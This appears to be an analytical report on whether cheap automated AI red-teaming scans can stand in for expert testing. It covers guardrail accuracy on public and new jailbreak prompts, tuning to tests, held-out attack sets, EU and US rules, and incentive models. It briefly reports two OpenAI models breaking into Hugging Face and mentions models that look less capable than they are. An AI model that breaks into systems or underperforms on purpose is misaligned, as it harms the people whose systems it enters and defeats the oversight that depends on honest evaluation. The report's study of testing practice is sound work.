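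Severity scores are further along. In March, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, announced a draft method for scoring ten risks of AI agents, such as misuse of tools and manipulation of memory (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed rating jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they apply and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Both methods could help customers decide which flaws to fix first, but neither can detect them.

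A software scan can often detect a vulnerability by checking a version number, but an AI scan has to attack the model. As a result, AI scans are slower and less certain, but customers also have few cheap alternatives to them.

### Models that change, and models that everyone shares

The company that runs a hosted model may update it without any action by the customer, so an application that refused an attack on Monday may comply on Tuesday. Checking often for such changes is the clearest advantage of a cheap AI scan, because no customer would hire an expert to do it every week. Customers should run the scan on a schedule, since a scan that runs only when they change their own software will miss the provider's updates.

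A small scan catches large changes but often misses small ones. If an update raised the failure rate from 1% to 10%, a 40-goal scan would record at least one failure 99% of the time, assuming independent goals and a perfect judge. If the rate rose only to 2%, that chance would be 55%, compared with 33% if the rate had stayed at 1%. The DeepSeek jailbreak shows why old attacks are worth keeping in these scans.

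Thousands of applications run on the same few models, so their owners can pay for nearly the same test. Suppose 1,000 customers run the default scan on one model, with goals drawn from a shared pool of 400. At 40 requests each, they send 40,000 requests and repeat each goal about 100 times. These scans don't test whether any of the applications follows its owner's rules, such as those about refunds.

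Testing the model once and publishing the result would be cheaper. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 78 model reports. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single attempt would break a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with one of its own, and also scores models on whether they answer harmless requests.

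Published scores can't fully replace a customer's own scan, because an application's instructions and documents can make the same model behave less safely. A short scan could check for that, leaving more of the budget for testing the customer's own rules. Each additional customer therefore benefits less from cheap scans of a shared model, unless the results reach other customers. With software, one report about a shared library can protect everyone who uses it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when a flaw might affect several models.

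### Who is asking

A program that writes outside its assigned memory has a bug no matter who triggers it, but whether a model's answer is harmful can depend on who is asking. In one of Young's test prompts, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get into the company's vendor database. A real supplier might need to know, but an impostor could use the answer to break in.

The ten guardrails gave the wrong verdict on 96.8% of Young's prompts with this kind of business setting. Some of those verdicts may count as wrong only because of how Young labeled the prompts. Young presents "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" as an example of a disguised attack, but a company that trains staff to resist fraud would want its chatbot to answer that question.

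Software also has flaws that depend on context, such as the reusable discount coupon that every web scanner missed. But context matters for far more of what can go wrong with a chatbot, so a default AI scan leaves more untested than a default software scan. Stock attack goals work best for requests that almost any company would refuse.

### Tuning to the test

Suppose an application complies with 20% of harmful requests, including eight of the 40 in a scan. Its developer adds a filter that recognises those eight and scans again with the same goals. The attack success rate falls to 0%, but the application still complies with 20% of other harmful requests. Forty clean results would normally give an upper bound of 7.2%, but that bound no longer applies because the goals are no longer a random sample.

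The developer may be acting honestly, since fixing what a test finds is the point of testing, and public attack sets can get into training data by accident. Kaur distinguishes behavioural safety (refusing particular wordings) from structural safety (avoiding the harm however someone asks for it). Software developers can also satisfy a scanner without fixing anything, but a proper fix for an SQL injection stops attacks the scanner never tried, whereas a model that learns to refuse one wording may still answer another.

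Young measured this gap on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The best guardrail, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. But about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, so a guardrail that lets nearly everything through scores higher on the public set. The last two columns correct for this by using Young's other figures to estimate how many harmful prompts each guardrail caught. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the ten harmless new prompts.

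| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

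The three guardrails that did best on public attacks lost much of their advantage on new ones. LlamaGuard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but almost all of that drop came from errors on harmless prompts. It caught few of the old attacks and about as many of the new ones.

Tuning to public tests would explain this pattern, but so would a difference in difficulty. The public prompts mostly make harmful requests openly, while Young wrote the new ones to disguise them as business or research. Young acknowledges that the experiment can't prove the guardrails had been trained on the public sets.

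*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. The detector protectai-v2 got a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on a set it had not seen. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The unseen set came from JailbreakBench, whose harmful prompts are mostly direct requests. A detector trained to spot attempts to override instructions might find none there, so part of the drop may come from using the wrong test.

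CAISI's hijacking experiment avoids some of these problems because it used the same agent throughout. Attacks written for that agent beat the best existing ones by a wide margin. Together with Young's results for the strongest guardrails, this is good evidence that a low success rate for known attacks can greatly overstate safety, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from tuning.

### Keeping some attacks secret

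The usual remedy is a held-out set of attacks that developers can't see before the test. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain such sets under controlled access, and that testers report how much better held-out families of attack work than familiar ones. Rewording a known attack would be a weaker test than using a new kind of attack. Gray Swan already keeps its benchmark items private and takes new attacks from public competitions (it lists 19).

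Secrecy and renewal have costs:

- Someone has to keep inventing attacks. A contest like Gray Swan's needs prize money, as well as people to run it and check the entries.
- Outsiders can't check a secret test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many supposedly harmful prompts were acceptable only because they could read them.
- Developers can't easily fix a failure when they aren't allowed to see the attack that caused it.
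- The secret may not last. Testing a hosted model means sending the attacks to the company that runs it, which could record them and train against them.

Testers can reduce these drawbacks by letting a trusted reviewer inspect the set and by publishing attacks once they retire them. A small company can make a cheaper version by writing 100 attacks on its own rules, using 50 to improve the application and saving the rest for a final check. If all 50 saved attacks fail, the company can rule out an attack success rate above 5.8% with 95% confidence, under the usual assumptions. If it then uses those 50 to fix the application, it needs new attacks for the next check.

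### Which lessons carry over

Software's lessons about organizing the work apply almost unchanged to AI red-teaming. A team should scan after every change, send the results to someone who can fix the problem, and use several methods because each misses different flaws. The warning about certificates also applies, since an examiner has the same reason to please a paying customer whether the product is a shop or a chatbot.

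Software practices for fixing flaws and sharing reports of them need adjustment for AI. A team that has fixed an AI flaw should retest with new wordings as well as the original attack. When products share a model, discovering a flaw could be more valuable than it is in software, but only after developers agree on how to name flaws and share reports. Until then, looking up known flaws by version number works for the software around a model but mostly not for the model itself.

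The value of a stable test is the lesson from software that applies least well to AI. If an AI scan changed as little between releases as Coverity's tool did, it would become easier to pass each year without a matching improvement in the applications' safety. Customers still need some stability to see whether an update has undone a fix, so sellers should report separate success rates for old and new attacks.

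## Do AI rules and buyers ask for a good test or for proof of a test?

When OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in early 2024, it gave red-teaming a prominent place on the launch page. Gillespie and colleagues cite this as an example of red-teaming used as reassurance for the public, governments and investors. Such reassurance is fair if the testing was good. To decide whether a test deserves to be called compliance theatre, it helps to ask three questions:

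1. Could the test have failed?
2. Would a failure have changed a decision?
3. Can an outsider tell a deep test from a shallow one?

Suppose a supplier offers a bank a chatbot with a clean report from a default scan. The chatbot could have failed the scan by producing hateful text, but not by making an unauthorized transfer, because the scan included no attack designed to cause one. If the bank had already signed the contract, a failure might have changed nothing. If the report gives only a failure rate of 0%, the bank can't tell whether the supplier sent 40 stock requests or employed experts to test the chatbot for a month.

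A "no" to the third question doesn't prove that the testing is theatre, because a supplier may test thoroughly and publish a single sentence about it. But customers can't tell that supplier from a careless competitor that publishes the same sentence.

### An early charge of "security theater"

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and classified 104 research papers. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they object that companies and officials offer it as an answer to every worry about AI safety, which "verges on security theater".

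The six exercises did fairly well on the first question. Each one exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. But crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to stick to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get. Harder subjects may therefore have gone untested.

None of the six exercises led a company to withhold its model. This is weak evidence that the exercises were for show, because a company can often reduce a problem without cancelling a launch, and six publicly reported cases aren't a representative sample. Still, Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell whether the companies had dealt with the risks adequately. They also note that a company's own staff may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who would recommend it usually can't enforce it.

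The exercises did worst on the third question. The organizers of only three of the six exercises published examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. The full set of attacks, 38,961 in total, was released for only one exercise, and the complete cost was published for none.

The research papers focused heavily on harms that people disagree about, such as hate speech. Sixty-nine papers studied only these harms, and 19 studied only harms that are unacceptable in any setting, such as leaks of private data. The line between the two groups is debatable, since Feffer and colleagues put bomb-making instructions in the first. The four default categories in Microsoft's scan have much the same focus.

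Some things have improved since. Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for red teams, including whether anyone could reproduce the exercise. A developer can rerun an automated scan far more easily than a contest with human volunteers. The group also criticised President Biden's executive order for not saying who should do the testing, with what resources and for which harms. European rules now specify much of this, at least for the most capable models.

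### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to do adversarial testing if they provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The experts who led drafting of the accompanying code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face this requirement.

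A bank that builds a chatbot on another company's model would not normally be one of them. The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, but lawmakers have postponed them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that they will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. European law therefore does not yet require most customers of push-button scans to red-team.

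According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the companies that the law does cover must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that the testing can be internal or external, "as appropriate". A company that wants to do the minimum might conclude that it can run a scanner and keep the log. But the scanner would have to test for systemic risks, which Microsoft's four default categories don't cover.

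The code of practice is much more demanding. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the law. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* does have a use for scans: while developing a model, a company should carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated. Before releasing the model, it must carry out a full assessment, and a default scan would fall far short of that:

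- The assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
- Testers need technical skill and knowledge of the risk, with a relevant doctorate or three years' experience as typical qualifications. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.
- They must try at least as hard as the relevant attackers would. Where appropriate, the company must give them a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible.
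- Some testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody predicted.
- Independent outsiders must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already assessed as safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

These requirements make it more likely that a model could fail a test. The code even calls for enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Similarly, bugs in Microsoft's scanner made some targets look safer than they were.

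The code also protects outside evaluators. A company that signs it may not train on their tests without permission. It also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules when they study a released model, and it can normally delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days.

A failure found in testing should change what a company does with a model, because it may release the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The weakness is that each company defines "acceptable" for itself. It must justify its definition and include a safety margin for errors in its tests, but a company keen to launch is still judging its own model.

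The EU's AI Office is better placed than most outsiders to tell a deep test from a shallow one, because companies must send it a report on each model. Since 2 August it has also been able to enforce the rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes its powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk.

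The office may not have enough people to check the answers properly. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while the code's drafters had called for 100 in the AI safety unit alone. Thirty-six people can read reports from 5 to 15 companies, but they would struggle to repeat many 20-day tests. The office also depends on companies to tell it what went wrong. In July, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from "a company blog post".

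Customers see less than the AI Office does. EU law protects the commercial secrets in a company's report, so a bank choosing between two models may not be able to find out which was tested better.

### Promises that developers write themselves

American states rely more on developers' own promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), though what counts as a violation is still unclear.

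New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

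Under such laws, whether a default scan is enough depends largely on what the developer has promised. A developer that promises 20 days of expert attacks and delivers ten may have broken the law, while a violation would be hard to prove against one that promises only "appropriate testing". This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. The fines are also small relative to these companies' revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01%, while the EU's 3% would be $300 million.

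Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the research organization SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored between 0% and 10% for using open-ended red-teaming to find risks that nobody had listed in advance. But some companies look for new risks in other ways. Meta scored 63% on a separate measure of monitoring for them after release, partly because it holds workshops with experts.

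These scores measure companies' written promises, so a company that tests well but has a sparse framework would score badly. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it scored, from the Emirati company G42. The low scores are still good evidence on the third question, because an outsider with only the frameworks can't tell how deeply most of these companies test.

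A company can also change its framework. Elon Musk's xAI included specific limits on dangerous capabilities in a July 2025 draft but left them out of the final version, published in August. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's limits in cybersecurity tests. They don't show that xAI removed the limits for this reason, but the final version no longer treats a result as a failure that the draft might have. Meta's framework is firmer because it commits the company to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that Meta can't reduce.

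Texas's 2025 AI law gives companies a different reason to test by offering a defence to those that discover their own violations through red-teaming or other testing. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, offered a similar defence to companies that also fixed the problem. Neither law set a minimum depth for testing, so even a shallow scan could qualify a company for the defence if it found the violation. But a clean report provides no defence, so a company that wants the protection has to run tests that can find violations instead of testing for show.

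### NVIDIA and its scanner

NVIDIA uses garak, its free scanner, on its own models. In NVIDIA's safety framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) call the scan "a highest-priority assessment of models before release". They compare it to the vulnerability scanners used in computer security, and value it because it can test far more scenarios than people could by hand and can be rerun whenever a model changes.

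Stelling and colleagues gave this framework 0% for open-ended red-teaming by third parties. Outside volunteers contribute attacks to garak, but mostly more examples of known problems such as jailbreaks and prompt injection. To score on this criterion, a company has to commit to having qualified outsiders look for kinds of risk it hasn't thought of, so the 0% doesn't measure how well garak works.

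Simkin and colleagues describe NVIDIA using expert operators as well as a scanner. These operators try to make a model misbehave and attack each guardrail separately. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 10% for this internal work, because its framework describes testing for known kinds of harm rather than an open-ended search. Its overall score of 16% was close to the median. NVIDIA had less reason than some companies to promise more, since, according to the framework, it wasn't developing frontier models at the time. The company has said elsewhere that human red-teaming is a critical part of its release decisions and that the findings go into its model documentation.

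The answers to the three questions are mixed. A model can fail a garak scan, and a failure might change a decision, because an independent committee has to approve the risk assessment of any model in NVIDIA's highest risk class. But the framework doesn't specify a garak result that would stop a release. Stelling and colleagues suggest the kind of limit NVIDIA could have set, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

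Outsiders would have trouble judging the tests from the framework. NVIDIA scores each hazard with the formula

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each of the other factors can be 0.5, 1 or 2, so the maximum score is 64. In an illustrative template, the risk of disinformation falls from 49 to 5 once NVIDIA adds safeguards, but no combination of the permitted scores gives 49 (the nearest is 48). A reader can't trace the numbers back to the scale, let alone to the results of a scan or a red team. Stelling and colleagues also find no explanation of why a remaining risk of 5 would be acceptable.

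### What buyers can ask for

Most companies that buy AI red-teaming don't develop frontier models, so pressure on them is more likely to come from customers, lawyers and insurers. Gillespie and colleagues expect smaller companies to turn to specialist firms when they need red-teaming to settle concerns about liability or regulation. Such a buyer needs a report it can show to someone else, and the test must be as thorough as that person requires.

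Buyers may not learn much from a general certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization, lets an auditor certify that a company has a proper process for handling AI risks. It doesn't specify how many attacks to run against a chatbot or what score counts as a pass. A scan could be useful evidence that the process exists, but two certified companies could test to very different depths.

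OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, is more helpful because it gives a detailed method. It divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the places an attacker could reach, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. A default scan covers exploitation and reporting, and only part of the rest. A customer could write the manual into a contract and ask what the tester did in each phase. But the manual is only guidance, so the customer would still have to decide what result is good enough.

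Some of the questions Feffer and colleagues proposed for red teams would also work well in a contract. A buyer could ask which version of the application the supplier tested, what kind of attacker the testers imitated, and how much time and access they had. The buyer should also ask what level of risk the supplier had decided to accept before it saw the results, and who was responsible for the fixes. A supplier that ran only a default scan could answer all of these honestly in a few lines, and the buyer would then know what testing had been done.

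The table sets out how much depth each rule or standard requires. The last column is a judgement.

| Rule or standard | Who it covers | Depth of testing | Would a default scan be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general models | State-of-the-art adversarial testing for systemic risks | No, because it tests for the wrong harms |
| EU code of practice | Providers of those models that sign it | Qualified testers, usually at least 20 business days, with open-ended and outside testing | Only as a lighter check during development |
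| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Largely what each developer promises | Depends on the promise |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar, with independent audits from 2028 | Depends on the promise, and later on the auditor |
| Texas defence | Companies accused of breaking the state's AI law | No minimum, but the test must find the violation | Yes, if it finds the violation |
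| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organizations that seek the certificate | No set depth for attacks | As one piece of evidence |
| OWASP manual | Anyone who adopts it | Eight phases, from planning to repair | No |

### Can a weak requirement harden?

Defenders of weak requirements argue that even a weak rule gets companies to start testing. A company that has to scan its chatbot must assign someone to read the results, and that person will probably learn what the scan misses. Lawmakers can also tighten a rule more easily once companies have the staff and tools to follow it.

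The history of safety frameworks partly supports this view. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of companies voluntarily pledged to publish them. Within two years, the EU and California had written these frameworks into their rules, and Illinois has since added audits. The EU's code should also become stricter as methods improve, because it requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations and defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice.

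A written requirement also gives outsiders something to measure companies against. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, with the code's requirement for outside testing. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision from each of its competitors. Companies could therefore promise much more without devising new provisions.

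But requirements can also weaken or stall. Six of the companies that made the Seoul pledge had not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment. The Biden order has been revoked, and the EU has postponed its high-risk rules. The card industry's experience is also discouraging. Scanners were still certifying a shop with serious flaws long after the industry made scans compulsory.

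Requirements seem more likely to become stricter when someone who can change them sees regular evidence of where they fail. The EU code's drafters wanted the Commission to review it at fixed intervals, such as every two years, and to set up a unit to follow developments in AI. In Illinois, much will depend on what the auditors examine and, as in Gujarat, on who chooses and pays them. An auditor who checks only whether developers kept their promises would have to approve one that promised a default scan and ran it.

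## Does a cheap scan weaken the incentive to look deeper?

A company whose customers accept any test report has a reason to buy the cheapest one. If it used to hire experts, it may stop hiring them, and the deep flaws they would have found will remain in its product. But a company that never tested its product may start. An invented example shows when each happens.

### Two companies, one price list

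Suppose a large firm is about to launch a chatbot. A test report that its customers accept would bring in contracts worth 60, in any unit of money. Without testing, the firm expects to lose 20 to shallow flaws and 30 to deep ones. An expert test costs 50 and removes both kinds, while a scan costs 2 and removes only the shallow ones. A small firm faces the same prices, but a report would bring it only 20, and without testing it expects to lose 8 to shallow flaws and 10 to deep ones.

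| Choice | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---:|---:|
| No test | −20 − 30 = −50 | −8 − 10 = −18 |
| Expert test | 60 − 50 = 10 | 20 − 50 = −30 |
| Scan, with a report worth as much as the expert's | 60 − 2 − 30 = 28 | 20 − 2 − 10 = 8 |
| Scan, with a report worth a quarter as much | 15 − 2 − 30 = −17 | 5 − 2 − 10 = −7 |

Before anyone sells scans, the large firm hires the expert and the small firm tests nothing. Once scans are on sale and customers accept either report, both firms scan, which makes the small firm's product safer and the large firm's less safe.

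If customers value the scan report at only a quarter of the expert's, the large firm goes back to the expert. The small firm still scans, and would do so even if customers placed no value on the report, because the scan costs 2 and avoids losses of 8.

For a firm that will do some kind of test, the expert test beats the scan when

extra value of the expert's report + deep losses avoided > extra cost of the expert test

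The large firm would pay 48 more for the expert than for the scan and avoid deep losses of 30. It would therefore choose the expert only if customers valued the expert's report at over 18 more than the scan's, which means valuing the scan report at less than 42.

### When other people bear the losses

The example so far assumes that the firm pays for all the damage. Suppose the large firm's deep flaws would also cost its customers 60, for example in stolen savings, and the firm would never have to compensate them. Switching from the expert to the scan would still leave the firm 18 better off. But for the firm and its customers together, the switch would save 48 in testing costs and add 90 in losses, a net loss of 42.

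Each small firm that starts scanning pays 2 and avoids 8 in losses, a net gain of 6. It would take seven such firms to make up for one large firm that gives up its expert. This comparison leaves out any harm that the small firms' shallow flaws would have done to others, and including it would strengthen the case for scans. The comparison also leaves out the value of the small firms' reports, since a report may only move customers from one seller to another.

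If the harm to others were below 18, dropping the expert test would benefit society as well as the firm, because the test would have cost more than the extra damage it prevented. If the harm is 60, making the firm pay more than 30% of it would be enough to keep the expert.

### What the example assumes

The example optimistically assumes that the expert finds every flaw and the firm repairs them all. In a survey by Cobalt, which sells human-led penetration tests, one in five security professionals said that penetration test reports lacked the depth they needed (*Pentesting Pulse Report Reveals Widening Satisfaction Gap*, Business Wire, 2026). Repairs are a bigger problem, since Cobalt's customers had fixed only 38% of the high-risk flaws that its testers found in language-model applications (*One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt). If the large firm avoided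 only 38% of its deep losses, the expert would save it 11.4 instead of 30. The firm would then choose the expert only if customers valued the scan report at less than 23.4.

The firm in the model also knows its expected losses, which real firms seldom do. A company that has never looked for deep flaws may assume it has few, and a clean scan report could encourage that belief. A bad report could instead persuade the board to pay for an expert.

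Finally, the example assumes that the firm buys either a scan or an expert test. In practice, it could run the scan first, fix the shallow flaws and hire the expert for a shorter job. If that cut the expert's price from 50 to 25, buying both would leave the large firm with 60 − 2 − 25 = 33. This beats the scan alone even when customers value the two reports equally, as would any expert price below 30. The cheap scan can therefore replace expert testing or make it affordable, depending on how much of the expert's work it saves.

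### Effort moves to what someone measures

Economists have studied a similar problem with teachers. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, they may spend less time on curiosity and writing, which the test doesn't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a general model of this. In a simple version, a worker divides effort between two tasks and earns

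pay = β + α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂

Here β is a fixed wage, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are imperfect measures of the effort on each task, and α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for each measured unit. If the worker finds the tasks equally tiring, they will put effort into both only when α₁ and α₂ are equal. When nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and a bonus for the first draws effort away from the second. An employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay only a fixed wage, provided the worker will do some work without a bonus.

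Unlike an open-ended search for new flaws, an attack success rate is easy to measure. A manager who sets a target for the success rate and only hopes for the search should expect the team to work on the target. The problem is the days that staff spend tuning the application to pass the scan, not the scan's price, which is a small part of the budget.

Holmstrom and Milgrom say an employer can correct the balance by rewarding the neglected task or by reducing the reward for the competing task. Lowering the value of the scan report from 60 to 15 in the invented example is the second approach. It works even if customers can't judge how well the expert worked.

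The model also implies that easily measured tasks should go in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. A company could give its developers a target for the scan and pay a different team a fixed fee for a set number of days of open-ended attack. Under the model, this is better than asking one security team to meet the target and also search for deep flaws in its spare time.

Regulation can produce the same imbalance between two safeguards. *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2016) models a firm with two security controls, only one of which a standard regulates. In this model, a stricter standard doesn't necessarily make the firm more secure. For example, suppose a content filter and a refund limit both protect a company from a manipulated chatbot. A rule that demands a very strong filter may lead the company to relax the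 refund limit, which no inspector checks. The conditions under which a stricter standard backfires in the model depend heavily on how the two controls are connected.

They also found that giving firms relief from liability for complying weakens the link between the standard and actual security. Some AI laws already give companies legal credit for testing. If a scan report halved the large firm's deep losses by protecting it in court, an expert could prevent losses of only 15 instead of 30, and the firm would choose the expert only if customers valued the scan report at less than 27. In the model, security and social welfare are higher when the firm bears more of the damage.

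Both papers are theory, so they show how a scan could weaken the incentive to look deeper, not how often it does.

### What the sellers gain

The seller of a scan may also have a stake in the result. A cloud platform earns money when its customers launch applications and keep using them, so it has some reason to avoid a scan that delays launches. A company that makes models has a reason to prefer attacks that its own models resist. Either could get a favorable score without falsifying anything, because the choice of attacks, judge and default settings can change the score a great deal.

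OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises this concern most directly. D'Angelo, Promptfoo's co-founder, published his jailbreak results for GPT-5.2 before the company joined OpenAI in March 2026. If he published similar results today, OpenAI would be reporting a poor score for its own model. The Next Web notes that, according to Promptfoo's website, teams at Anthropic and Google also use the tool. OpenAI's competitors therefore depend on a tool that OpenAI controls. In June, OpenAI (2026) also began winding down its own product for evaluating models and recommended Promptfoo to its users.

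Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, write in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool will stay open source and keep supporting many companies' models. They also expect access to OpenAI's research to help customers catch flaws earlier. The open licence is a safeguard because anyone can copy the code and continue the project without OpenAI. But it doesn't oblige OpenAI to pay for research into attacks that would embarrass it. Outsiders could check for bias by running versions from before and after the purchase on the same models, to see whether the newer one tests OpenAI's less rigorously. Nothing published so far suggests that it does.

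A company that sells guardrails has the opposite incentive, because each flaw its scanner finds is a reason to buy protection. *Introducing Lasso's Expanded Automated AI Red Teaming* (Elkaim, 2026) describes the security company Lasso's scanner, which draws on a library of more than 300,000 attacks. Each finding comes with a recommended rule for Lasso's guardrail, and the company was adding a one-click way to create these rules.

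Elkaim's defence is that red-teaming without repair "stops at the finding", and Facebook's experience with its lists of unfixed bugs supports this. Lasso also describes rerunning the same attack after the fix, but a filter that stops one wording may miss another. A guardrail may also be the wrong repair. If an agent can issue refunds it never should, the company should remove that permission, but Lasso earns nothing from recommending this.

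Customers can use these opposing interests. In April 2026, Palo Alto Networks added a direct connection from its scanner to agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, so customers can have a company other than Microsoft test their agents. Palo Alto Networks also sells guardrails, so it may be too quick to report flaws. If both companies' attacks are equally good, a clean result from a seller that would profit from finding flaws is more reassuring than one from the platform's owner.

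### Do scans free experts for harder work?

The hopeful view is that scans complement experts, because if software repeats the known attacks, experts can spend their time on those that need knowledge of the system. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) turns this into a method for sorting audit tasks into those that software does alone, those where it helps a person, and those reserved for people. NCC Group, a British company that sells expert security testing, made a similar case to its investors in its *Unaudited interim results for the period ended 31 March 2026* (2026). It argues that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck, and that clients now need help deciding which flaws matter and repairing them.

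NCC Group's accounts also provide some of the few hard figures on spending, though they cover security testing in general, not AI red-teaming. Revenue from technical assurance, its expert testing business, fell from £104.0 million to £88.4 million in the year to September 2025, a 15% drop after adjusting for exchange rates, according to the company's *Annual report and accounts for the year ended 30 September 2025*. In the following half-year, technical assurance revenue was flat at £45.0 million, while consulting grew by about 20%.

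It's unclear from NCC Group's results whether automation displaced its testing. Large American technology companies, the clients best able to automate the work, cut their spending on NCC's testing. But they could also have hired their own testers, moved to a competitor or cut costs. About half of the bad year had passed before Microsoft opened the preview of its AI scan. Growth in Britain is evidence against displacement, and NCC doesn't report how many tests it carried out.

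Surveys of buyers mostly show rising budgets. The large American firms in Pentera's December 2025 survey spent an average of about $300,000 a year on penetration testing. About 70% planned to spend more in 2026, and only 5% planned to spend less. The American average in an earlier Pentera survey was $187,000, according to BetaNews' *Enterprises shift to software-based pentesting*. The two surveys probably covered different kinds of firms, because the later average is 60% higher, yet most firms in the later survey planned increases of no more than 10%.

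A bigger penetration testing budget doesn't necessarily pay for more experts either. In an earlier survey by Pentera, which sells automated penetration testing, half of the security chiefs called software-based testing a primary method. A firm could cut its spending on experts, buy more software and still report a larger budget.

Hiring figures are no clearer. In the December survey, 64% of firms said securing AI was raising their spending without adding staff, and 35% expected to add staff. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that about a third of organizations planned to hire more full-time security staff in 2026. None of these figures cover the outside specialists who do much of the expert testing.

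Cobalt's surveys suggest that fewer organizations prefer fully automated testing, but not necessarily that more are using human testers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports that the share of organizations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% to 9% in a year. But Cobalt's *2026 AI and Pentesting Pulse Report* (2026) describes the 20-point drop as one in full automation "as a preferred approach", and organizations can prefer a mix of software and experts without being able to afford it. In the same research, 60% said they needed stronger testing of language models, but only 42% planned to do more human-led red-teaming.

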